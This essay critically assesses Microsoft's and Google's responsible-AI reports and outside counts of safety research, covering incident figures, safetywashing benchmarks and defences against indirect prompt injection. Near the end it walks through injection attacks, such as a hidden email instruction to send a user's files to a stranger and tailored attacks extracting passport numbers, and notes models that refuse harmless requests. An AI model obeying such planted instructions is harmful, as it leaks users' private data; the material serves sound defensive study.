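Outside auditors have checked part of the system. In early 2025 Microsoft 365 Copilot, the company's assistant for office work, was certified under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how organisations manage AI. By 2026 nine products were certified. The certificates make it less likely that Microsoft ignores its written procedures for these products. They are weaker evidence that the procedures reduce harm, because the standard concerns management and Microsoft was a key contributor to it.

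### Results before and after a fix

The best evidence in the reports is in the case studies, a few of which include measurements from before and after a change. In the 2024 report, NewsGuard, an organisation of journalists that rates news sources, tried to get Microsoft's image generator, Designer, to illustrate well-known false stories about politics and elections. Of the 275 images Designer produced, 12 per cent were problematic. Microsoft improved its filters and safety instructions, ran the failed prompts again and reported that 3.6 per cent of the images were now problematic.

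A second test like this was missing when Amazon strengthened the filters on Nova 2.0 Lite. However, it is unclear what total Microsoft used to calculate the 3.6 per cent. Twelve per cent of 275 is 33 images. If Microsoft had repeated only those 33 prompts, with one image each, it could not have got 3.6 per cent, because one failure would be 3.0 per cent and two would be 6.1. But 10 failures out of the original 275 is 3.6 per cent. If Microsoft calculated it that way, about 10 of the 33 prompts that failed the first test, or 30 per cent, still got through. The fix would still be a real improvement, but the headline figure of 96.4 per cent "successfully mitigated" would overstate it. Microsoft also ran the second test itself, on prompts it already knew about. New prompts from NewsGuard would have shown whether the filters worked more generally.

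A year later Microsoft reported that one of its Phi-4 models had guessed sensitive attributes, such as a speaker's personality or country of origin, in 27 per cent of test prompts. Instructing the model not to do this cut the rate to 0.4 per cent, but Phi-4 is an open model, and developers who build on it can leave the instruction out.

The case studies in the 2026 report are vaguer about safety. Microsoft writes that tests of Copilot Cowork, an agent that sends emails and manages calendars, showed "a higher degree of resistance" to attacks, but doesn't give a rate or say what it was higher than. In a manual review of more than 2,000 pictures from the image generator MAI-Image-2, "only a very small number" were potentially harmful. That could mean two pictures (about 0.1 per cent) or forty (about 2 per cent). At those rates, a million generated pictures would include 1,000 or 20,000 potentially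 harmful ones.

Yet the report gives exact figures for productivity. Developers using GitHub Copilot finished certain coding tasks 55 per cent faster, and human-resources teams using an AI assistant handled 20 per cent more cases. Microsoft can evidently measure its products and publish the results, as it did for safety in its two earlier reports.

Even so, the image-generator case shows a review leading to a real change. Testers of the first version, MAI-Image-1, noticed that it could add children to a scene when nobody had asked for them, for instance in a picture of people on a trampoline. Microsoft made the filter more sensitive for safety, accepting that it would also block some harmless pictures. Readers cannot tell how typical this case is of the other 2,500.

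### What the incident figures show

Pre-release reviews should reduce problems after release, so incident figures are a natural check on them. In 2025 the Microsoft Security Response Center, which investigates reported faults, received more than 11,000 submissions, of which just over 600 became full AI safety or security cases. Microsoft does not say how many of the other submissions concerned AI.

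Microsoft classified 28 per cent of the cases, the largest group, as "not a vulnerability". Adding those it judged "not a safety harm" and those it could not reproduce brings the share with no confirmed problem to about 40 per cent. Information disclosure made up 21.3 per cent and "AI-derived harm" 13 per cent, which would be about 80 cases. Microsoft warns in an endnote that the data are noisy and that readers should take the results as "directional rather than precise".

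These are the closest the 2026 report comes to outcome figures, and Microsoft was right to publish them with the caveat, but they can't show whether its products are getting safer. The number of reports depends on how many people are looking for faults and how easy it is to report one, so a rise could be good news. Microsoft does not give the severity of the cases, how long they took to fix, or comparable figures for the previous year.

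Microsoft had made a more reassuring claim in its 2025 report, that every incident in 2024 involved someone trying to misuse a product or get past its security, and none came from a malfunction in ordinary use. This claim depends on what Microsoft counts as an incident. A chatbot that confidently gives a wrong answer about a medicine has malfunctioned in ordinary use, but the error would probably never reach an incident-response team.

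One case in the 2026 report shows the limits of pre-release review. Outside researchers found that attackers could use Copilot to open files without leaving the usual trace in a customer's audit log. Microsoft searched more than 90 million security records, found no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw, and fixed it. Experts had reviewed Microsoft 365 Copilot's risks before each release, so they had apparently missed this one. The number of serious faults that outsiders find in reviewed products would be a good measure of the quality of the review.

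### Why 99 per cent says little about a course

All three reports give the same completion rate for Microsoft's compulsory course on business conduct, which includes material on responsible AI. The rate is better than Amazon's "tens of thousands of hours" in one respect, because it is a share of all employees. A rate of 60 per cent would have been a sign that Microsoft did not enforce its own rule.

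Once the completion rate is near 100 per cent, though, it stops being informative. For example, 800 of 1,000 engineers might be able to recognise a Sensitive Use and know that they must report it after one version of the course, but only 200 of 1,000 after another. If the course is compulsory and managers chase the people who haven't finished, 990 engineers will complete either version, so the completion rate measures how well managers enforce the requirement.

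Microsoft has revised the course and describes responsible AI as one of the most prominent topics in the latest edition. The rate was already 99 per cent, so it could not show a large improvement in the course, and it would not have fallen if the revision had made the course worse.

The review programme offers a better test of the course, because it depends on employees noticing that a product needs review. Microsoft could count the Sensitive Uses that its experts discovered only after the responsible team had failed to report them. If that number fell after a new edition of the course, the course might be part of the reason, though confirming that would take an experiment.

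The optional courses have a different problem, because their counts mix people with attendances. In 2024, seven sessions on responsible AI drew 6,798 attendees "cumulatively", so someone who went to all seven could have been counted seven times. Between January 2026 and the latest report, more than 45 sessions reached just over 4,000 attendees. The average audience fell from about 970 to about 90. That may be an improvement if specialised classes have replaced large lectures, but it would look like a decline in a table of training figures.

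### The team that the headcount missed

In March 2023 the technology newsletter Platformer reported that Microsoft had eliminated its ethics and society team as part of 10,000 layoffs. The team had about 30 members at its peak in 2020, including engineers, designers and philosophers. A reorganisation in October 2022 had moved most of them elsewhere in the company, leaving about seven. Former members said their job had been to show product designers how to apply the company's AI principles, which other staff often found too abstract to use.

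Microsoft replied that it remained committed to responsible AI and had spent six years adding people to work on it, both in product teams and in its Office of Responsible AI. That office, which writes the company's rules, still existed after the layoffs.

Fourteen months later, Microsoft reported that its responsible-AI community had grown by 16.6 per cent in the second half of 2023, from 350 people to over 400. The comparison starts in July, about four months after the team's closure, so the loss could not have affected the growth figure. Even if the comparison had started in January, the seven departures, equal to 2 per cent of 350, would have made little difference. The report's timeline of the programme lists six launches, commitments and publications for 2023, but not the closure.

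Headcount also gives very different jobs equal weight. Only "more than half" of the 400 worked on responsible AI full-time. The community includes over 140 Responsible AI Champions, whom senior leaders choose from their existing staff. More than 50 of them joined in 2023. A company could lose seven full-time specialists, appoint 50 champions who keep their old jobs, and truthfully report an increase of 43.

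Microsoft's explanation may still be right. Ali and colleagues found that responsible-AI staff often saw a product only when its launch was close, and a champion who already works on the product can raise a problem months earlier than a separate team could. But this works only if the champions have the time and skill to do what the specialists did. To judge that, readers would need to know how many full-time staff are in each kind of role, and how many have joined and left. The 2026 report gives neither, and without a staff total, outsiders would now find it harder to notice even a much larger cut.

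## Google's 300 papers and what outside counts of safety research find

Google's *Responsible AI Progress Report* (2025) lists, as "responsible AI outcomes to date", more than 300 research papers on responsibility and safety, $120 million for AI education, and 19,000 security professionals who took an online risk assessment. An evaluator would call the papers and assessments outputs and the money an input.

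The 2025 report gives no start date for the 300 papers. In *End-to-end responsibility* (2024), published nine months earlier, Google claimed more than 300 papers on responsible AI since 2012, an average of about 24 a year. Google also left the date out of the blog post announcing the 2025 report, Google's *Responsible AI*. At least one news story, *Google releases responsible AI report while removing its anti-weapons pledge* (2025), describes the 300 as papers published in 2024, which overstates the average annual rate about twelvefold. Nguyen had made the same mistake with Microsoft's 30 tools.

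Google's count of "more than 300" papers, like Amazon's count of 70 tools, did not change from one announcement to the next. But Google's 2025 report lists 19 publications from June 2024 to January 2025, all later than the original count.

One of Google's older figures is hard to reconcile with the 300. In an earlier update on its AI Principles, Google reported more than 200 research papers and articles in the preceding twelve months. If all of those were among the 300, little more than 100 would be left for the rest of the period since 2012. More likely, Google counted more loosely in that update, since it included "articles" and anything on a topic related to the principles. In early 2022, according to Google's *An update on our work in responsible innovation*, the company put together a public collection of more than 200 responsible-AI papers. That figure fits better with a total of 300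 two years later.

Google has not published its rule for which papers it counts. Its list of 19 recent publications includes a post from its security blog, a policy paper on the benefits of AI for science, and the technical report for Imagen 3, an image generator. Google does not say whether these are among the 300. It points readers to two public archives of its research, which is more than Amazon has done for its 500 papers, but readers who searched them still could not tell which 300 Google counted.

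### Individual papers instead of a total

Google's *Progress Report* (2026) gives no total for papers, and neither does the post announcing it, *Our 2026 Responsible AI Progress Report*, by Google executives Richardson and King (2026). Google now describes individual studies, including a framework for testing how much AI helps at each stage of a cyberattack and a method for writing rules of behaviour for robots. Readers can look these up and judge them, though Google chose which ones to describe.

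In 2025 Google claimed that the research in its 300 papers directly informs its launch evaluations and safeguards. The best support for this is in the 2024 report, which connects a few papers to particular practices. Google and other companies adopted model cards, short documents on what a model is for and how well it performs, after a 2019 paper proposed them. Reviewers who assess risks before a launch drew on a 2023 paper that classifies the social harms of algorithms. In February 2024, Google used a privacy method from another 2023 paper to train language models for its phone keyboard in more than seven languages. These examples show changes that outsiders can investigate, but not whether the changes made the products safer.

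Google did keep publishing the number of exercises run by its Content Adversarial Red Team, which tries to make products generate harmful material. The team had conducted over 150 by the 2025 report, and the 2026 report gives over 350 "in 2025 alone".

The increase is probably larger than it looks. Google did not say what period the 150 covered, but in May 2024 it had described a team doing this kind of work as new, so the figure probably covers everything the team had done since it started. The annual rate more than doubled if that was one year's work, and rose more than fourfold if it was two years' work.

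Reporting the number by year is an improvement, and if Google continues, readers will be able to track it over time. They will also need to know what counts as an exercise, because a week of attacks on a new product and an afternoon on a minor update could each count as one. For the same reason, the counts don't show that Google tests three times as much as Microsoft, which reported more than 100 red-team "operations" in 2025. Google also doesn't report how many launches the team tested or how often it found a serious fault.

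### Eleven papers in 2024

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) gives a much smaller count of 11 safety papers in 2024 for Google DeepMind, the company's main AI laboratory. The institute is a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from AI, and its paper count is one of 37 indicators that a panel of experts uses to grade nine companies.

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | January to May 2026 | Total |
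|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 7 | 11 | 20 | 8 | 46 |
| Google DeepMind | 13 | 11 | 9 | 7 | 40 |
| OpenAI | 2 | 12 | 9 | 5 | 28 |
| Meta | 0 | 5 | 1 | 3 | 9 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| DeepSeek, Mistral, xAI and Z.ai | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The institute includes research that is plausibly helpful for averting large-scale risks, either from people who misuse AI or from systems that act against their developers' intentions. Its examples include

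- mechanistic interpretability, which is the study of how a model's internal workings produce its behaviour;
- scalable oversight, or ways for people to supervise AI systems whose work they cannot easily check;
- unlearning, which means removing dangerous knowledge or abilities from a trained model; and
- tests for dangerous capabilities.

It leaves out model cards, research mainly about making models more capable, and papers on hallucinations, which are false statements that models generate as if they were fact.

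Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs the website AI Lab Watch, compiled the original list, which ends in July 2025. The institute's staff extended it to 31 May 2026 and added the five companies at the bottom of the table. "Plausibly helpful" is a matter of judgement, so some of the change since mid-2025 may come from the change of compilers. But the institute links to the full list of titles, so readers can dispute individual entries.

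A zero in the table means that the compilers found no qualifying publication, but a company can do useful safety work without publishing it. The institute elsewhere praises Z.ai, a Chinese developer, for building some safety research into its products. The counts also ignore the size of each project. Gemma Scope, a large set of tools for looking inside one of Google's open models, was released with a paper, so it counts once, the same as a short paper reporting a single experiment.

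### Why 300 and 11 can both be right

Much of the gap comes from the different periods covered. Google's 300 papers span more than twelve years, an average of 24 a year. The institute's 11 papers are from a single year, and are a little under half that average.

That average probably understates Google's recent output. If its collection grew from about 200 papers in early 2022 to about 300 in May 2024, Google was publishing more than 40 a year over that period. This estimate is rough, because both totals are minimums and may have been counted under different rules, but it would make Google's annual count about four times the institute's. Some of the remaining difference arises because Google counts papers from the whole company, while the institute counts only those from Google DeepMind.

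Most of the remaining difference is probably due to topic. Of the 19 publications in Google's 2025 report, three clearly meet the institute's rule, judging by their titles. One tests whether weak models can judge the work of stronger ones, and the other two, including the Gemma Scope paper, are about sparse autoencoders, a tool for interpretability. Perhaps three more are arguable, such as a paper on the limits of unlearning. The other 13 or so seem to fall outside the rule. They include a set of methods for finding unfair answers to medical questions and a study of how young people in India and the United States decide what to trust online. If the list is typical of Google's responsible-AI research, the institute would count between a sixth and a third of it. Google chose the list, so it may not be typical.

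A fairness paper on how to stop a health chatbot from giving worse advice to some patients is responsible-AI work by any ordinary definition, but the institute would not count it. So the institute's count of 11 papers is not evidence that Google neglects responsible AI, and Google's count of 300 is not evidence that it does much research on catastrophic risks. Both counts can be accurate because they cover different kinds of research.

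### Eighty papers from three companies

Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, used a rule close to the institute's. They counted technical research on developing AI systems that are unlikely to cause large-scale harm through misuse or accident. A paper had to meet three conditions:

1. Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI published it on its website, or the first author listed one of them as an affiliation.
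2. It came out between January 2022 and July 2024.
3. It was relevant, which they judged from the title and abstract and, if they were unsure, from the rest of the paper.

They searched the companies' websites by hand and used a program to search the titles in a large public archive of preprints for relevant words. They found 80 papers.

Under the condition about authors, a paper whose first author was a university student would not count, even with five co-authors from OpenAI, unless OpenAI also put it on its website. Delaney and colleagues also left out papers from Google Brain, Google's second AI group, published before it merged with DeepMind in April 2023, but counted the combined laboratory's papers afterwards. If a Brain researcher had written similar papers in March and May of that year, only the second would have been eligible.

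An error in Delaney and colleagues' code excluded some relevant preprints from the first version of the study. They published a corrected version in September 2024, with an apology and a link to the original. This is a good reason to trust the study more, because they had released their code and list of papers, so others could check the correction. Outsiders would find it very hard to detect a similar mistake in Google's count of 300 papers.

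The corrected count agrees fairly well with the Future of Life Institute's. Delaney and colleagues found about 2.6 papers a month from the three companies. The institute's table lists 56 papers from the same companies for 2023 and 2024, or about 2.3 a month. The periods overlap only partly, but the similarity suggests that the low numbers come from the narrow definition rather than one compiler's unusual choices about which papers to include.

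### One study, two shares

Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) used a broader definition in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* and counted many more papers. They included research on safety and reliability across a product's whole life, including bias, privacy, policy and problems that appear after launch. They compared five companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) with six American universities, which together published 9,439 papers on generative AI between January 2020 and March 2025. Of these, 1,178 were about safety and reliability.

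To find them, Strauss and colleagues first searched titles and abstracts for words such as "safety", "privacy", "control" and "evaluation", and about half of the papers matched. They then used an OpenAI model to filter the matches for papers that were really about safety and reliability, which removed about two-thirds. The total therefore depends heavily on how the model applied the definition. It is unclear which model they used, because the paper names o3-mini in one place and o4-mini in another.

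The abstract's total of 1,178 is a count of whole papers, 383 from companies and 795 from universities. For most of the analysis, though, Strauss and colleagues divide each paper among its authors' institutions. If two of a paper's four authors work at OpenAI, OpenAI gets credit for half a paper. This method lowers the totals to 255 for companies and 438 for universities.

One table lists the 255 company safety papers beside 1,272 papers labelled "All Generative AI", and the 438 university safety papers beside 3,140. Despite the label, the larger numbers leave out the safety papers. Adding them back gives 1,527 and 3,578, the totals that Strauss and colleagues use elsewhere. The safety share is therefore about 17 per cent for companies and 12 per cent for universities, rather than 20 and 14. The whole-paper figures work the same way, since they add up to the abstract's 9,439 only if the safety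 papers are counted separately.

| | Companies | Universities |
|---|---|---|
| Safety and reliability papers, divided by authorship | 255 | 438 |
| Other generative AI papers | 1,272 | 3,140 |
| All generative AI papers | 1,527 | 3,578 |
| Safety share | 17% | 12% |
| Safety share, counting whole papers | 15% | 12% |

The correction is small, and safety still makes up a larger share of companies' published research than of universities'. But universities published many more safety papers in total. From the same table, a university asking for grants could quote the totals and a company asking for lighter regulation could quote the shares.

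### Which company comes first?

The ranking of companies is just as sensitive. In the Future of Life Institute's count, Google DeepMind led in 2023, OpenAI in 2024 and Anthropic in 2025. OpenAI led by a single paper in 2024, so one disputed entry would have produced a tie. If the institute had stopped counting at the end of 2024, Google DeepMind would have been first overall, with 24 papers to Anthropic's 18.

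Strauss and colleagues' figures for all generative AI research add more possible winners. They combine Google and Google DeepMind.

| Measure | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme-risk papers, 2023 to May 2026 (Future of Life Institute) | 46 | 40 | 28 |
| All generative AI papers, 2020 to March 2025 (Strauss and colleagues) | 62 | 969 | 64 |
| Citations of those papers | 8,127 | 69,453 | 17,709 |
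| Citations per paper | 131 | 72 | 278 |

Citations are a common measure of quality because researchers cite papers they find worth mentioning. But citation totals depend on a few very successful papers. Strauss and colleagues note that their data seem to omit OpenAI's 2022 paper on training language models to follow instructions, which has about 13,000 citations. Including it would raise OpenAI's total by nearly three-quarters. For safety papers alone, Google DeepMind published more than any of the six universities, but Anthropic and OpenAI had more citations.

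The data sources also differ between companies. Strauss and colleagues took Google's papers from OpenAlex, an open database of research, which had none of Anthropic's. For Anthropic and OpenAI, they added material from the companies' own websites, including research blog posts. They did not do this for Meta, and they warn that its figures are probably too low.

Dividing the institute's counts by the totals for generative AI gives about 74 per cent for Anthropic, 44 per cent for OpenAI and 4 per cent for Google DeepMind. These aren't proper statistics, because the two sources cover different periods and only one divides papers among institutions. Still, the gap between Google and the others is too wide for those problems to explain. Extreme risks make up a much smaller share of Google's published research than of Anthropic's.

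That does not mean Google is less careful. Its huge research department works on many subjects, and closing half of it, while sparing safety research, would double the safety share without producing one more safety paper. The number of safety papers is therefore a better measure than the share for judging how much a company contributes to research on extreme risks. The share of research staff or computing power that goes to safety would be a better measure of a company's priorities, and paper counts are a poor substitute for it.

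### What the papers are about

The total matters less than the distribution across topics, which is where Delaney and colleagues' study is most useful.

| Topic | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Enhancing human feedback | 31 | 39% |
| Mechanistic interpretability | 19 | 24% |
| Robustness to unusual inputs | 10 | 13% |
| Safety evaluations | 9 | 11% |
| Power-seeking tendencies | 3 | 4% |
| Honest AI | 3 | 4% |
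| Safety by design | 2 | 3% |
| Unlearning | 2 | 3% |
| Model organisms of misalignment | 1 | 1% |
| Multi-agent safety | 0 | 0% |
| Controlling untrusted AIs | 0 | 0% |

Research on human feedback improves a training method that uses people's rankings of a model's answers, and Amazon uses this method in post-training. The method began as a safety technique and makes chatbots less offensive. It also makes them more helpful, so a company has a commercial reason to pay for this research even if it doesn't care about safety.

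It would be unfair to call all of this safetywashing. Delaney and colleagues point out that there is no clear boundary between safety research and capabilities research, and a paper can contribute to both. But for anyone deciding where to spend public or charitable money, these 31 papers are different from work that companies have little reason to do. The study names three such topics on which it found few papers or none, and expects progress to be slow without outside money:

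- model organisms, which are small models that researchers deliberately train to deceive or misbehave so that they can test safety methods on them;
- multi-agent safety, which concerns the risks when AI systems interact with one another; and
- safety by design, which includes attempts to prove mathematically that a system will behave in a certain way.

The zero for multi-agent safety also depends on the definition. DeepMind had published papers on how AI agents interact, but Delaney and colleagues found none specifically about making those interactions safe. Google's 2026 report describes a more recent paper, from September 2025, on what could happen when large numbers of agents trade with each other faster than people can supervise. A December 2025 paper considers networks of specialised agents that could together do what none could do alone, and recommends controlled markets and automatic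 "circuit breakers". These papers would add only two to a total of dozens, but a table of topics would no longer show zero for multi-agent safety.

Strauss and colleagues found that companies increasingly publish on alignment, meaning work to make models behave as people intend, and on testing models before release. Research on ethics and bias now comes mainly from universities. Only 67 of the 1,527 company papers, or 4 per cent, dealt with a set of high-risk uses and problems after launch. Nine were about medicine, eight about misinformation and six about behaviour such as flattery and persuasion. None of the papers on behaviour covered addiction to chatbots or relationships with them, although families had already sued one chatbot company over harm to teenagers.

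The true share is probably higher than 4 per cent, because these figures come from a keyword search. A paper counted as medical only if its title or abstract mentioned hospitals, health insurance or clinicians. Google's paper on unfair answers to medical questions has none of those terms in its title, so it would have counted only if its abstract included one. Still, the keywords would have to miss most of the relevant papers for the subject to be well covered. The same search put the share for universities only slightly higher, at 6 per cent.

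What companies publish also differs greatly from what they do. Only four papers in the database were about moderation and filtering, and two concerned advertisements on Google. Yet Amazon, Google and Microsoft all describe filters as a main defence against harmful output. They must have learned a great deal about when these filters fail, but very little of it has reached the research literature.

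Strauss and colleagues blame commercial incentives, along with a belief among AI researchers that catastrophic risks matter most. Companies have good reason to fear lawsuits if they publish detailed records of how their products fail. Delaney and colleagues list more sympathetic reasons for keeping safety research private. For example, a paper on how to defend a model may help people attack it, and staff may not want to spend weeks writing up a result that their colleagues already use.

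A paper count depends on a company's willingness to publish as well as on how much research it does. Strauss and colleagues found that several institutions published fewer generative AI papers in 2024 than in 2023, with an especially steep drop at Google DeepMind. They cite a Financial Times report that the laboratory was holding back research to protect its competitive position. In the Future of Life Institute's table, Google DeepMind's safety papers also fell, from 13 in 2023 to 9 in 2025. The laboratory may have done less safety research, or it may have done as much and published less. Google could settle the question by reporting how many researchers work on safety each year.

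## Whether published safety research makes a company's models safer

A count of safety papers, whether Google's 300 or an outsider's 11, weights every paper equally. A paper makes its company's models safer only if the work is about safety, the findings are sound and the company uses them. A count doesn't show whether a paper meets any of these conditions, and each condition needs different evidence.

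### Is the work about safety?

Researchers usually measure progress with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks that give each model a score. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, tested whether safety benchmarks measure anything besides general ability. They worked in four steps:

1. They scored a range of models on 12 capability benchmarks, in subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common-sense reasoning. They analysed 26 chat models separately from 27 base models, which lack the training that turns a model into an assistant.
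2. They rescaled the scores so that every benchmark had the same average and spread.
3. They extracted one common factor. Models that do well on one capability test tend to do well on the others, and a technique called principal component analysis finds the weighted sum of the 12 scores on which the models differ most. That sum is a model's capability score. Among chat models, it accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation.
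4. They scored the same models on each safety benchmark, reversing the scale where necessary so that higher meant safer. Then they compared each safety ranking with the capability ranking, using Spearman's correlation. It is 1 if the two orders are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

Here is the last step for five invented models. A jailbreak is a prompt written to make a model break its safety rules.

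| Model | Capability score | Truthfulness test | Jailbreaks resisted |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −3 | 30% | 80% |
| B | −1 | 45% | 90% |
| C | 0 | 40% | 50% |
| D | 1 | 60% | 70% |
| E | 3 | 70% | 60% |

If *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks and *n* is the number of models, the correlation is

1 − 6 × (sum of *d*²) ÷ (*n*³ − *n*).

On the truthfulness test, only B and C are out of order, by one place each. The squared rank differences add up to 2, and the correlation is 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. On the jailbreak test, the rank differences are 3, 3, 2, 1 and 3, their squares add up to 32, and the correlation is 1 − 192/120 = −0.6. A company that replaced model A with model E could announce that truthfulness had risen from 30 to 70 per cent, even though it had only built a more capable model.

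Ren and colleagues found real benchmarks of both kinds. These are some of the results for chat models:

| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Answers questions about long passages (used in scalable-oversight research) | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers people prefer | 0.79 |
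| Discrim-Eval | Treats groups alike in decisions such as loans | 0.33 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resists them | −0.31 |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

The capability benchmarks had an average correlation of about 0.68 with each other, so TruthfulQA ranked these models much like another capability test would. Ren and colleagues treated correlations below 0.4 as low. Ten of the 22 language-model measures in their main results were above 0.4, which fits their conclusion that "around half" of safety benchmarks are open to safetywashing.

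A benchmark's name did not reliably show which half it fell in. For example, the Brier score and root-mean-square calibration error are both common measures of calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. The Brier score had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy, while root-mean-square calibration error had a correlation of 0.20. The Brier score adds a second term to the calibration error, and that term shrinks as a model gets more answers right. A more accurate model can therefore get a better Brier score even if it is no better calibrated.

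### Does it matter if capability explains the score?

A property that improves with capability can still be worth having. If a larger model gives fewer false answers about drug doses, patients are safer whatever the cause. Ren and colleagues' argument is mainly about credit and effort: a problem that shrinks as models grow needs less work from safety researchers, who could work on one that won't shrink. This is useful to someone deciding which research to fund, but a hospital choosing between two models should care how many false answers each gives, and has little reason to care why.

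The correlations are also across different models, whereas many papers compare one model before and after a change. Suppose researchers apply a new technique to a single model, and its truthfulness score rises from 50 to 65 per cent while its capability scores stay the same. Greater capability can't explain that gain, even though truthfulness and capability are correlated across models. Ren and colleagues accept that the Brier score may work well in this kind of comparison, but argue that researchers tend to abandon such controls once a benchmark becomes popular. Their study is therefore stronger evidence against a company's chart of safety scores rising from one model to the next than against its published papers. Because they rated benchmarks rather than papers, their results don't show that half of all safety papers are safetywashing.

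More capable models are not always safer, either. Those in the study knew more that would be useful for weapons. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) similarly argues that OpenAI's GPT-5 may count as less safe than its GPT-2, because GPT-2 could not help anyone design a weapon. An improvement in general knowledge could both raise a model's truthfulness score and make it more dangerous.

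### Newer tests of the result

The 2024 study used models that are now old. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 39 of them for safety, and found similar patterns for models from before and after October 2024. Benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability benchmarks than with other benchmarks on the same subject. The correlations with capability were negative for privacy and unsafe behaviour, so more capable models did worse on those benchmarks.

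Desai and colleagues found that BBQ, a set of questions about social stereotypes, is often the only bias benchmark reported in recent commercial releases. They also found that accuracy on BBQ tracked reasoning benchmarks more closely than it tracked other bias benchmarks. One question asks who is strong, given only that Maria and John often go to the gym together. The right answer is that nobody can tell, but a model might answer "John" either because it is prejudiced or because it reasons badly.

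Desai and colleagues found that refusal was a clear exception. Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones, and neither tendency simply reflected a model's capability. The researchers also warn that benchmarks on the same subject may disagree because "safety" covers many different properties, and such disagreement would not make any of them a bad test.

Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, examined four benchmarks for AI agents and found that how strongly a benchmark's scores correlate with capability can depend on the scoring formula. In R-Judge, a model reads records of agents' actions and labels each one safe or unsafe. The official score correlated at 0.76 with a standard knowledge test, but the share of safe records labeled correctly correlated at only 0.16. Worse, a program that answered "unsafe" every time would get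 an official score of 0.69, higher than five of the 21 models tested.

They also show how easily a small sample can mislead. With seven models, they saw an apparent trade-off between two of the benchmarks, a correlation of −0.64, but with 18 models the correlation was 0.02. Ren and colleagues had 26 chat models, and two unrelated rankings of 26 would have a correlation beyond ±0.39 about one time in twenty. Chance could therefore explain a correlation near their cutoff of 0.4 much more easily than their results around 0.8.

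Safety research can still help. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of research on how agents fail, concludes that training aimed specifically at safe behaviour reduced agents' vulnerability substantially more than general capability gains would predict.

### Spotlighting, from paper to product

Some research is clearly about safety, so only the other two questions are in doubt. One example is spotlighting, Microsoft's defence against indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI system will read for a user. For example, a user might ask an assistant to summarise an email that contains an instruction, in white text, to send the user's private files to a stranger. The model receives the request and the email as one stream of text, and may follow the instructions in both.

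Hines, Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting*, proposed marking the untrusted text and telling the model never to follow instructions inside it. They tested three ways to do this:

- delimiting, which puts a symbol at the beginning and end of the text;
- datamarking, which puts a special character between all the words; and
- encoding, which rewrites the whole text in a standard code that a capable model can read.

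The researchers generated 1,000 documents containing variations on one simple attack, an order to ignore the task and reply with a single keyword. Without spotlighting, the attack succeeded more than half the time on GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model. Delimiting roughly halved the rate. Datamarking cut it to 3.1 per cent when the model was summarising a document and 8 per cent when it was answering questions about one. Encoding cut it to 0 per cent for summaries and 1.8 per cent for questions.

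The paper's headline result, a fall from over 50 per cent to below 2 per cent, seems to refer to encoding. But encoding also made GPT-3.5 Turbo much worse at its ordinary work, and Hines and colleagues advise against using it with models of that generation. They recommend encoding for stronger models such as GPT-4, and at least datamarking for the rest. In the experiment, datamarking gave less protection than the headline result suggests.

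Microsoft (2025) says it uses spotlighting internally and offers it to customers as one of several defences. It had announced the method as "a powerful technique to neutralize poisoned content", but now says that spotlighting makes an attack less likely to work and can't guarantee that it will fail. Microsoft therefore adds other layers, including filters that look for hidden instructions, limits on which files an assistant can open, and a rule that the user must approve an email before Copilot in Outlook sends it. The company does not name the products that use spotlighting or report how often attacks still succeed in them.

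### A rival tests the defence

In May 2025, Google DeepMind published *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025), a test of eight defences, including a version of spotlighting similar to datamarking. The researchers used three automated attack methods in one scenario, where the attacker tries to obtain a user's passport number through a calendar tool. The passport numbers were fictional, and the model was Gemini 2.0 without the other safeguards that Google's products add.

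| Defence | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| None | 97–100% |
| Spotlighting, against attacks not tailored to it | 13–75% |
| Spotlighting, against tailored attacks | 65–82% |
| A written warning not to reveal private information, against tailored attacks | 0–11% |

Spotlighting helped, but far less than in Microsoft's experiment. Hines and colleagues' figures may be accurate for the simple attack and the models they tested. But a real attacker can study a defence and try again, so the result against tailored attacks is the better guide to how much spotlighting alone would protect a product. That result covers only one scenario on one company's model, and Shi and colleagues did not test encoding. The written warning did better, although it could also stop an assistant from sharing details that the user wants to share.

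Shi and colleagues also found that models that follow instructions better are sometimes easier to attack, so Google could not expect the problem to disappear as Gemini became more capable. Google trained Gemini 2.5 on examples of successful attacks and the correct responses to them. On a fixed set of 1,799 old attacks, the success rate fell from 92 per cent on Gemini 2.0 to 18 per cent on Gemini 2.5. With fresh attacks designed for Gemini 2.5, the average reduction was only about 47 per cent, and one method still succeeded 94.6 per cent of the time in the calendar scenario. Adding the written warning reduced that rate to 6.2 per cent.

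Shi and colleagues describe what Google changed in a named model and give results from before and after, which is good evidence that the company used its safety research. They add that without the fresh attacks, they would have overestimated how secure the model was.

Using research this way depends on safety staff having access to the people and systems that build the models. According to Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety*, Google was moving its 90-person AI responsibility team out of DeepMind into global affairs in August 2026. Critics feared that the team would lose access and independence. A count of the team's papers would not show such a loss, at least at first, because work already under way would still be published.

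### Research that stays inside the company

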